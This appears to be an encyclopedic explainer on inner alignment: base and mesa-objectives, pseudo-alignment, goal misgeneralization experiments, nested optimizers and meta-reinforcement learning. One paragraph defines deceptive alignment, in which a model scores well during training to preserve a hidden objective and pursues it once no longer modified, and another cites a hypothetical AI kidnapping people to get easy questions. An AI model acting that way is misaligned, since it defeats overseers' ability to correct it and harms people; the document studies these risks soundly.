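# Nested learned optimization and the base-objective versus mesa-objective account of inner alignment

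## Base objectives, mesa-objectives and the two alignment problems

Inner alignment is the AI safety problem of making sure that a trained AI system pursues the objective its training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined the problem and introduced most of its vocabulary. Training a neural network is a search through a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well. The paper considers what follows if the program found is itself a search procedure with its own objective. There are then two searches, and the objective of the second may differ from that of the first.

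A training algorithm sets a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to improve its score on an *objective function*. Developers choose this function, which turns performance into a single number. When lower numbers are better, people usually call it a loss or cost function. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains to undergraduates that training means tuning the parameters to minimize this function. *Gradient descent*, the usual method, repeatedly computes the direction in which a small change to the parameters would improve the score fastest and takes a step that way. In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and collects numerical rewards. The trained network supplies the *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and the objective is generally the total reward expected from that policy.

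### Being optimized and optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an *optimizer* if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent, which searches through parameters, and a route planner both qualify. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers, like the cap, have been optimized but are not optimizers themselves. The definition depends only on internal structure, so two systems with identical behaviour can be classified differently.

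The paper defines optimizers by their internal structure rather than their behaviour. A behavioural definition, of the kind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" would suggest, would call a system goal-directed whenever that description predicts it well. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the paper avoids this approach because it aims to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. That depends on how simple such a program is and how easily gradient descent can reach it, and both are hard to judge without some idea of the program's internal structure. However, the paper's definition is difficult to apply. Asked how many existing networks met it, Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most did not.

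The *base optimizer* is the process, usually gradient descent, that searches over algorithms, and the *base objective* is the criterion it selects them by. If the algorithm it finds is itself an optimizer, that algorithm is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion by which it chooses its own outputs is the *mesa-objective*. "Mesa" (below) is meant as the opposite of "meta" (above). Programmers write only the base objective; the mesa-objective is whatever the search found that performed well in training.

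The *behavioural objective* is a third kind of objective, the one a system appears to an observer to pursue. More formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. Even a bottle cap has one, the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap. On AXRP, Hubinger gave the more useful example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. It plainly behaved as though it were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics, which gradient descent had kept because they won games, and that it had no very coherent mesa-objective.

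A mesa-optimizer is a neural network that implements an optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues warn against taking the term to mean a subagent that has emerged inside the network. The base optimizer, gradient descent, produces the mesa-optimizer by shaping the network, which then runs the algorithm it has learned.

Why would training turn up a search procedure at all? The paper's main argument concerns variety. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which demands its own policy. Let $P$ be the total optimization effort of the base optimizer, $x$ the effort that the learned algorithm puts into the situation in front of it, and $f(x)$ what the base optimizer must spend to build an algorithm capable of $x$. The base optimizer has to spread what is left over all $N$ situations, while the learned algorithm can aim everything at one. Each situation therefore receives

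$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, this is largest where $f'(x) = N$. A more varied environment justifies devoting more optimization to an algorithm that does its own searching. This is a toy model, as Hubinger and colleagues say. Real situations share much of their structure, so heuristics tuned on some of them also work for others.

### What the base optimizer selects

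If a mesa-optimizer does arise, its relation to the base optimizer takes a compact form. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over situations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

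The right-hand part describes the network, which computes the policy that does best by its own mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The left-hand part describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear in the left-hand part. The base optimizer never inspects it, and it affects the choice of parameters only through the resulting policy.

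Two settings of the parameters can have different mesa-objectives whose best policies coincide in every training situation. Their base scores are then equal, and more training on the same situations will not separate them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, suggest that the outcome then depends on either chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, or the model's *inductive biases*, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. Neither gives any particular reason to expect the intended objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that these biases may well favor a stand-in for the base objective, because a stand-in is often simpler to represent and less computationally demanding to pursue.

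A small example in the 2019 paper illustrates that better data does not always help. In training, the reward depends on a lamp that always turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed and never otherwise. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The data distinguish the two objectives, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But selection depends only on the system's behavior, which is the same for both objectives, so it does not favor either one.

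The formula also assumes that the network computes the best policy for its mesa-objective, and there is still more room for error if it doesn't. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. Because the robot mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, it cleans well and training favours it, until it learns that the dirt still exists.

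### Red doors

The paper's standard example is an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which in these mazes agrees exactly with an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red. The agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may fail to navigate them at all. It may go to the blue door, in which case it is *robustly aligned*, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective both on the training data and in new kinds of situation. Or it may navigate competently to the red objects, in which case it is *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

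Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment very close to this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting occasions when it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent had followed colour rather than shape, although the reward function had been correct throughout. The experiment shows the outward pattern of pseudo-alignment, but not that the network was performing a search.

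*Outer alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. If the programmers of the maze wanted the agent to seek doors, outer alignment was perfect, but the agent still failed because it sought red things. Inner alignment is not enough either if the base objective is wrong, because a robustly aligned mesa-optimizer will then pursue the wrong objective everywhere.

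The paper's most worrying case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer has a different objective from the base objective and understands that training will modify it if it scores poorly on the base objective. It therefore scores well to preserve its own objective. Once it expects no further modification, it pursues the mesa-objective instead.

Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative, and their nearest real-world precedent was an analogy with evolution and the human brain. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) have since studied a more direct candidate in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner, and found that some channels in its working memory hold its future moves. Learned weights extend paths forwards from the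 boxes and backwards from the targets, prune those that hit obstacles, and let the stronger of two competing paths suppress the other. Erasing the contents of 59 such channels reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not carry paths.

Taufeeque and colleagues present this network as an existing mesa-optimizer, with the activations serving as a learned measure of value. That measure differs from the training reward, though harmlessly. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the activations do not encode path length at all, and the network tends to choose short paths because they connect first. This is good evidence of learned planning. Whether the network strictly meets the 2019 definition is more debatable, because part of what it optimizes for comes from the mechanics of the search rather than from an objective it represents.

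### Goal misgeneralization and current usage

Most networks have not been examined this way, which makes a term that relies only on behaviour attractive. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system keeps its capabilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues define it as a case where the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. This definition does not require the system to perform internal search or even to represent a goal internally.

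In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. Shah and colleagues found a case in a language model, Gopher. They prompted it with ten worked examples of evaluating sums with two unknown quantities, each of which included questions to the user about the missing values. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output a question about the value of 6. They distinguish such failures from a loss of capability, as when an agent gets stuck after someone turns its view upside down and there is no goal to attribute to it.

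Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization. This is true only of pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers, since a robustly aligned one does not misgeneralize its goal. In the terms of "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), goal misgeneralization is a gap between the base objective and the behavioural objective, whatever inside the system causes it.

Some recent work still uses the two-level vocabulary. A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), defines base optimizer and mesa-optimizer much as Hubinger and colleagues did, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) matches a misspecified goal to outer alignment failure and relates goal misgeneralization to inner misalignment. Other work keeps a similar division but does not describe it in terms of two optimizers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misalignment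 to two sources, specification gaming (a flawed specification) and goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same pair, with the coin as its example.

Hubinger's own usage has also loosened. His November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. This description no longer mentions a mesa-objective. The change may matter little for a single trained model, but it matters more for a stack of optimizers, because the stricter sense specifies which objective has to agree with which.

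The 2019 paper mostly discusses two levels of optimization, with brief remarks on meta-optimizers (systems whose assigned task is to produce a good optimizer) and on chains of AI services that develop further services. Its definitions allow for more levels. A mesa-optimizer could be a learner that keeps fitting itself or other systems to new information after gradient descent has finished training it. Its relation to what it produces would then be somewhat like gradient descent's relation to it. What happens to the base objective, the mesa-objective and the gap between them when the mesa-optimizer is a learner that shapes further learners?

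## Which optimizer counts as base when there are more than two

Suppose gradient descent finds an optimizer, which then finds a third optimizer. The middle one is a mesa-optimizer because gradient descent found it, but it also seems to be a base optimizer because it found the third. *The human's role in mesa optimization*, a blog essay, observes that people discussing inner alignment usually mention only two optimizers. *Institutional AI* (2026) also describes inner alignment with two levels, as uncertainty about whether a network pursues the base objective or one it has developed internally.

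Under the 2019 definitions, the middle optimizer can be both a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer. The glossary of Hubinger and colleagues does not require a base optimizer to be outermost or a mesa-optimizer to be innermost. The terms are relative, like "parent" and "child", since one person can be both, though not in relation to the same person. However, a base optimizer must search through algorithms, so a planner that searches only through moves in a game can be a mesa-optimizer but not a base optimizer.

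On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger gave a test for counting levels of optimization. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether he would be a "mesa-mesa-optimizer" if he planned his year, decided to play Go and then planned his moves. Hubinger thought not, because Filan would probably be using the same mental machinery for both. To add a level, Filan would also have to search over possible ways of optimizing and choose one. By this test, making one plan as part of another usually does not add a level.

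### Optimizers made on purpose

The 2019 paper distinguishes mesa-optimization from *meta-optimization*, in which the task itself is to produce a good optimizer. An example is training a system to help tune gradient descent. In mesa-optimization the task can be anything, such as solving mazes, and an optimizer appears because searching helps with it. The definitions therefore differ in what the designers asked for, as well as in the difference of position that the prefixes suggest.

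Hubinger and colleagues accept that meta-optimization also produces a kind of learned optimizer, but say it is not the kind that concerns them. Their two safety worries may explain why. The first is that optimization may occur when nobody intended it, which is not a risk for people who set out to build an optimizer. The second is that the optimizer may have the wrong objective, which can happen whether or not anyone intended to build one.

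Hubinger's usage is sometimes looser. On AXRP he described mesa-optimization as what happens when gradient descent "itself becomes a meta optimizer". Strictly, gradient descent isn't a meta-optimizer, because nobody gave it the task of producing an optimizer. But the remark fits the idea that "meta" and "mesa" refer to the upper and lower processes in a pair.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, blurs the distinction further. The 2019 paper cites Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues, who trained networks on many reinforcement learning problems and claimed that the networks had acquired their own learning procedures. These researchers wanted to produce a learner, as in meta-optimization, but they did so by rewarding success on the problems and letting gradient descent find the learner, as in mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues described this as meta-learning that makes use of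 mesa-optimization, and considered it the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

For inner alignment, whether anyone specified an optimizer's objective matters more than whether anyone wanted the optimizer. A designer who wanted a learner but left its objective to training has the same problem as one who never expected a learner.

### Services that develop services

The paper's best evidence that the base and mesa roles are relative is its discussion of Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's model of how superintelligent systems might develop. In this model, general-purpose learners develop services, which develop further services, until the last ones perform specific tasks. Humans take part at every layer. Hubinger and colleagues note that each higher service can be seen as a meta-optimizer of the services below it.

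The paper then describes two ways mesa-optimization could still occur. First, the final service could be a mesa-optimizer, with the next-to-last service as its base optimizer. The next-to-last service is itself a product of the chain, so the paper does not reserve "base" for the outermost process. Second, a service in the middle could be an optimizer "in two respects", as a mesa-optimizer relative to the service above it and a meta-optimizer for the one below.

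The paper offers another reading of the first case, in which the entire chain from the first service to the next-to-last counts as one base optimizer. It does not specify this combined optimizer's objective.

The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" are harder to apply to longer chains. Outer alignment compares the base objective with what the programmers want, and the paper assumes that programmers chose the base objective. In the middle of a chain, the objective acting as the base may be one that nobody chose. "Outer alignment" could then compare the programmers' intentions with either the objective at the top of the chain or whichever objective is currently acting as the base. These two readings are the same when there are only two levels, so the paper's account doesn't require a choice between them.

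### Levels and loops

Numbering the levels avoids some of this ambiguity. Level 0 is the outermost optimizer under discussion, and level $k$ shapes level $k+1$. Each level has a search space $S_k$, the set of options it chooses from, and an objective $O_k$, the criterion it uses to choose. At the innermost level, $S_k$ contains actions or other outputs. At every other level, $S_k$ contains settings that determine the optimizer at level $k+1$. The loss $L_k$ is $-O_k$.

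For two levels, let $\Phi$ be what level 0 chooses, $\theta$ what level 1 chooses, and $T$ a task drawn at random from some collection. Then

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L_0(\theta_{\Phi,T};\,T)\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad \theta_{\Phi,T} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_1(\theta;\,T,\Phi).$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop, in which a learner set up by $\Phi$ minimizes its own loss on one task. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which chooses the $\Phi$ whose learner has the lowest average outer loss. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) writes meta-learning as the left-hand part and leaves the inner minimization implicit. It also gives a version in which $\Phi$ is the learner's starting point.

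Suppose each task is to guess a hidden number, which is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and the inner and outer losses are both the squared error of the final guess. $\Phi$ is the learner's first guess. Feedback then moves the guess towards the hidden number, but the inner loop stops halfway. If the learner starts at 0, it finishes at 1 or 5, and the average loss is 13. If it starts at 6, it finishes at 4 or 8, and the average loss is 4, which is the best possible. The outer loop therefore chooses 6, even though 6 is never the right answer. If the inner loop always ran to completion, every starting point would do equally well. The formula is an idealization because real inner loops often stop early.

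The formula has the same form as the one for a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer, so it does not by itself distinguish meta-learning from mesa-optimization. The two differ in where $L_1$ comes from. If designers wrote $L_1$, they can compare its definition with that of $L_0$, but if $\Phi$ determines it, they have to infer it from the trained system.

A third level adds another loop. Let $\psi$ be what level 1 now chooses, namely the settings of an optimizer at level 2, which chooses $\theta$. Leaving out the tasks to keep the formula readable,

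$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi^* &= \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_0(\theta_{\psi_\Phi})\big],\\
\psi_\Phi &= \arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_1(\theta_\psi;\,\Phi)\big],\\
\theta_\psi &= \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_2(\theta;\,\psi).
\end{aligned}$$

As with two levels, level 0 selects only on the final result. It influences $L_2$, the innermost objective, less directly than it influences $L_1$, because it can change $L_2$ only by changing the level-1 optimizer, which then chooses different settings for level 2.

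Behrouz and colleagues also give each optimization problem an objective and a set of permitted parameters, but they order the components of a system by how often they update. If components A and B update equally often and B needs A's state for its computation, A counts as faster. If neither needs the other's state, they share a level. Under this ordering, momentum (a running sum of past gradients) and attention both count as levels. Two components can be on different levels merely because they update at different speeds, even if neither set up the other. Such a pair has no inner alignment problem, because neither component selected the other's objective.

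### One maze under three labellings

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, a blog post about optimizers that create further optimizers, includes a maze example with three levels of optimizers. In 2023 its author added a note calling the post confused and withdrawing its main advice, to avoid mesa-optimizers altogether, but the maze is still a useful test case.

In a more detailed version of the example, the training mazes are square grids with the entrance at (0, 0) and the exit always in the far corner, at (10, 10). At level 0, gradient descent searches through network weights, and $O_0$ rewards reaching the exit. At level 1, the trained network searches through route-finding programs, and $O_1$ favours programs whose routes would end at (10, 10) in a maze of the usual size. At level 2, the program the network picks searches through routes, and $O_2$ is distance from the entrance. All three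 objectives agree in every training maze.

The designers want the agent to reach the exit without trampling flower beds. Nothing in the reward depends on flower beds, and the training mazes contain none.

There are at least three ways to label this system. The *relational* labelling compares every adjacent pair, starting with the designers' intention and $O_0$. The *compound* labelling treats gradient descent and the network as one base optimizer, as the 2019 paper allowed for the chain of services. The *end-to-end* labelling compares the designers' intention with the agent's final behaviour and leaves out everything in between. The table applies all three labellings to four new mazes, with $O_0$ as the compound optimizer's objective.

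| New maze | Route ends at | Relational | Compound | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size, exit at (0, 10) | (10, 10) | Gap between $O_0$ and $O_1$ | Inner failure | Failure |
| Double size, exit at (10, 10) | (20, 20) | Gap between $O_1$ and $O_2$ | Inner failure | Failure |
| Double size, exit at (20, 20) | (20, 20) | Both of these gaps | No failure | Success |
| Usual size, exit at (10, 10), flower bed on the route | (10, 10) | Gap between intention and $O_0$ | Outer failure | Failure |

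Only the relational labelling distinguishes the first two mazes. In the second maze, the network's objective picks out the correct square, but the agent still misses the exit. Someone who checked only that objective would find nothing wrong. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* quotes an earlier essay in which Hubinger described this difficulty as one of "forwarding" a safety guarantee from the training process to the learning process inside the model. But the relational labelling requires knowing $O_1$ and $O_2$, which for a real network would take the kind of reverse engineering that researchers did on the Sokoban player.

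The end-to-end labelling requires no such knowledge, and it catches three of the four cases. It misses the third maze, where the agent reaches the exit only because the exit is in the far corner. It can also lead to an incomplete repair. Designers who saw the agent fail in the second maze might add larger mazes to the training set but keep the exit at (10, 10). This would penalize the distance-maximizing program, and the failure might disappear. But the network could still be selecting programs that reach (10, 10), and it would then fail again if the exit moved. Moving the exit during training would penalize both mistaken objectives.

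*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* argues that it does not really matter to the base optimizer which of the two inner objectives the whole system pursues, since neither is the base objective. This is a reasonable way to judge whether alignment has failed, but it is less helpful for deciding what to change.

The compound labelling is useful when nobody can inspect the middle of a stack, but its results depend on the objective one assigns to the compound. With $O_0$, the two mazes get the same label. With $O_1$, the criterion that directly selected the route-finder, the second maze is still an inner failure but the first becomes an outer failure, because $O_1$ differs from what the designers want. The first maze then falls into the same category as the flower bed, although fixing the maze failure requires different training mazes and fixing the flower bed failure requires a different reward.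 Neither choice fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer well, because the merged system contains two objectives and may not consistently pursue either.

### Outer from one level, inner from another

The gap between $O_0$ and $O_1$ therefore has two names. If gradient descent is the base optimizer, the gap is inner misalignment, because a learned optimizer has a different objective from the process that trained it. If the network is the base optimizer relative to the route-finder, $O_1$ is the base objective, and its mismatch with the designers' wishes is outer misalignment. Both descriptions are correct and refer to the same fact. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* avoids the double naming by numbering the gaps. Level 0 alignment is between human values and the base objective, Level 1 is between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and Level 2 is between the mesa-objective and the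 objective of the optimizer nested inside the mesa-optimizer.

In ordinary machine learning, practitioners can either write the base objective directly or train a model to supply it, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in the blog version of the 2019 paper. Suppose practitioners train a network to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward for a second system. If the predictions become inaccurate in new situations, the second system has an outer alignment problem. For the first network, the same error is a failure to generalize, and it is inner misalignment in the strict sense only if that network is an optimizer whose objective caused the error.

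Definitions of inner alignment also differ in what they compare. *Outer vs inner misalignment* calls the distinction difficult to pin down and offers "three and a half" definitions of it. It begins with a rough version, in which an inner-aligned policy tries to act in accordance with human preferences. The 2019 paper instead compares the mesa-objective with the base objective, so a system that faithfully pursues a faulty reward is inner-aligned by the 2019 definition but not by the rough one. In a stack of more than two optimizers, the rough version would compare every level with the designers' wishes, while the 2019 version would compare each level with the one above.

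Numbering the levels does not settle every dispute over whether a failure is inner or outer. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* describes an AI that is rewarded for answering questions correctly and kidnaps people to make them ask it easy ones. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, which suggests that the reward was at fault, making the failure outer. But rewarding correct answers seems right for a system whose only job is to answer questions, so the failure could also be called inner. The example needs only two levels, and the disagreement is about how far the reward for a narrow task should reflect the other things people want.

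## Reinforcement learning that produces a second reinforcement learner

The two meta-learning papers that the 2019 paper cites both date from November 2016. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) calls its method deep meta-reinforcement learning, and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes using a slow learning algorithm to produce a fast one. Both systems are small by today's standards, but they are still the clearest engineered cases of a learner inside a learner, because the researchers wrote the outer objective themselves and could switch off the outer loop to see what learning remained.

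### Learning with frozen weights

Both groups used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. At every step the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, updates its state and chooses a new action. The same rewards also go to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the network's weights. Write $W$ for the weights, $h_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ for the action and reward, and $m$ for a task drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. Then

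$$W^* = \arg\max_{W}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad \text{where} \quad h_t = f_W(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \quad a_t \sim \pi_W(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

The left-hand part is the outer loop, at level 0, which searches for the weights $W$ that collect the most reward across many tasks. The rest describes the inner loop, at level 1, which changes the state $h_t$ while the network works on a single task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in RL², the state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets for each new task, while the weights change only once every several episodes. After training, the researchers freeze $W$, so any improvement during a new task must come from changes in $h_t$.

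The general formula for two nested loops had a minimization in each, but here the inner loop has only an update rule, $f_W$. The weights found by training determine whether this rule amounts to optimizing something, and if so, what.

### A bandit with two arms

A bandit problem is a choice between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown odds. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Otherwise the reward is 0. The better arm stays the same throughout an episode but changes at random between episodes.

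A player who knows these rules starts with a belief of 0.5 that arm A is better. A win on A is three times as likely if A is the better arm, so the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} = 0.75.$$

If the next pull of A loses, that is equally strong evidence against A, and the belief returns to 0.5. A loss on B is as much evidence for A as a win on A. The player therefore needs to remember only one number, $n$, which goes up by 1 after a win on A or a loss on B and down by 1 after a loss on A or a win on B. The belief that A is better is $3^n/(3^n + 1)$.

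Both arms are equally informative, so pulling the one that looks worse gains nothing. The best strategy is to pull A when $n$ is positive, B when it is negative and either when it is zero. A network can play optimally by keeping a running count in its state. The outer loop favours weights that produce such a count because they earn more reward, even though no one specified that the network should count.

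### What the trained networks could do

In one experiment with harder bandits, Wang and colleagues drew each arm's probability of reward independently from between 0 and 1. They trained a network with 48 recurrent units for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, then tested it on new bandits with the learning rate set to zero. They measured *regret*, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. The frozen network had less regret than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than a third, the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they indicate what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance.

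Another task showed that the networks could give up reward to gain information. Of eleven arms, one gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. On the first of five pulls, the expected reward was 0.55 for this informative arm and 1.4 for any other. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, then used the remaining four pulls on the arm that gave 5. A rule that repeats whichever arm has given the most reward would not do this.

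Duan and colleagues trained a larger network, with 256 recurrent units, on bandits with up to 50 arms. The table gives the average total reward in three of their nine settings.

| Setting | Random play | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

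RL² could slightly outscore the Gittins index in short games because the index is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. In the longest game with the most arms, RL² fell well behind. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, and it then did as well as the index. The network could therefore run a better algorithm than the one it had learned, but the outer loop had failed to find it. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes RL² as mimicking the best possible strategy for the training tasks if the outer loop reaches its optimum, though this result shows that it may not.

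The method also worked with images as input. Duan and colleagues let a network explore a small maze twice, with the target in the same place both times. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. Occasionally it seemed to forget where the target was and started exploring again. Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow had monkeys choose repeatedly between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Their best networks learned which of two new images brought the reward after only one trial. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached this level.

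What a network learns this way depends on the tasks it trained on. Networks trained on linked arms, where a good arm always comes with a bad one, did about as well as the Gittins index on other linked bandits but badly when the arms were independent. Suppose a player that relies on the running count faces two independent arms, A, which pays with probability 0.6, and B, which pays with probability 0.9. If A wins a few times at the start, the count rises and the player takes this as evidence that B is bad. Once the count reaches 3, the chance that it ever falls back to zero is only about 30%, so the player will probably never try B again. Like the cleaning robot in the 2019 paper, the player has a false belief, in this case about how the arms are related, though an observer might conclude that it has the wrong goal and prefers A for its own sake.

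### The prefrontal cortex as the inner learner

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that in the brain, too, one reinforcement learning system trains another. On the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But the prefrontal cortex also seems to learn from reward through changes in its activity. The paper treats the prefrontal cortex and the areas it connects to as a recurrent network. In this model, dopamine slowly adjusts the network's connections over many related tasks, until the network's activity implements a second, faster learning algorithm.

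The paper tests this idea by simulating earlier experiments. In one, people played a bandit task whose odds were stable for a while and then started to switch. They learned faster when the odds were switching, as they should, because old evidence goes out of date sooner. The simulated network did the same with its weights frozen. The outer algorithm had trained it with a learning rate of 0.00005, but the network's own effective learning rates were orders of magnitude larger. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the odds were, and suppressing the two units that tracked this most closely made the network learn more slowly.

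These simulations show that a slow dopamine-driven process could produce a fast learner, but not that it does so in the brain. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes more direct evidence from a task in which the rewarded choice kept reversing. Learning across sessions relied on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on activity there. If the hypothesis is right, the dopamine system is the base optimizer for the prefrontal learner, and evolution, which produced the dopamine system, is another optimizer outside both.

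### Reward, the reward input or something else

The outer objective in all these systems is the expected total reward. The inner objective is less clear because nobody wrote one. The network could be pursuing the payout that the outer loop scores, the number that arrives on its reward input, or something correlated with both, such as reaching a red block in the maze. In training, the input is an exact copy of the payout, so networks that differ only in which of the two they pursue get the same score. A network that only keeps a running count may not have an objective at all, as "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines the term.

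When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input in 2016, the network's performance fell to chance on every bandit. This shows that the network needs the input, but it would need it as evidence under any of these objectives.

Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposes a more informative test. Researchers would train an agent that can observe its previous reward, then change the observed reward at test time. If the agent stores its goal internally, it should either keep optimizing the old reward or fail to optimize either one. If its goal refers to the reward signal in its environment, it should switch to the new reward.

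One of the 2018 simulations comes close to this. It imitated an experiment in which researchers blocked or triggered dopamine release in rats as they chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a large, risky reward. Wang and colleagues gave a network the dopamine-like error signal as input instead of the reward. With the weights frozen, they artificially raised or lowered this signal, and the network's choices followed the signal rather than the payout, shifting as the rats' had.

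However, this does not show that the network was pursuing the signal. Suppose researchers invert the reward input in the two-armed bandit, so that the network receives a 1 when the arm pays nothing and a 0 when it pays. A network that keeps the running count will settle on the worse arm, but so will a network whose objective is the real payout, because the false input is its only evidence.

Separating these possibilities requires a task in which the network can perceive each one independently. For example, every payout in training could drop a coin into a visible tray, send a 1 to the reward input and light a lamp, with the outer loop scoring only the coins. At test time, one arm would drop coins, a second would send 1s and a third would light the lamp, so the network's choice would show which signal guides it. If it chose the arm that sends 1s, it might still be treating them as evidence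 of coins it had failed to see. Researchers could check by first letting it see, in the same episode, that the 1s now arrive without coins. This would give the network a reason to ignore the 1s if it uses them only as evidence, but not if it pursues them. The check works only if the network has learned to revise its trust in a signal, which ordinary bandit training would not teach it.

### The 2020 dispute over search

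In 2020 these results led alignment researchers to argue about whether anyone had observed mesa-optimization. The argument began when Adam Scholl wrote about an interview with Matthew Botvinick, who co-wrote the 2016 and 2018 DeepMind papers. Botvinick recalled that the second learning algorithm had surprised the group. He said it was bound to appear in any system with a memory when reinforcement learning trains that memory on a series of related tasks. Scholl took this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce it.

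Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, replied that the result followed from basic theory. In a bandit problem the player cannot see which arm is better, so any good policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it should be expected to find ones that depend on past rewards, and the finding is almost no evidence about whether the weights encode a search. Shah did not object to calling the result a learned learning algorithm, only to treating it as surprising.

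Shah's argument is convincing for the simple bandits. The perfect player of the two-armed game checks whether a count is above or below zero, which is hardly a search. Duan and colleagues themselves described their method as solving a problem in which the agent cannot observe which task it faces. The argument shows that an agent with frozen weights can improve without search, but it does not rule out search in harder tasks.

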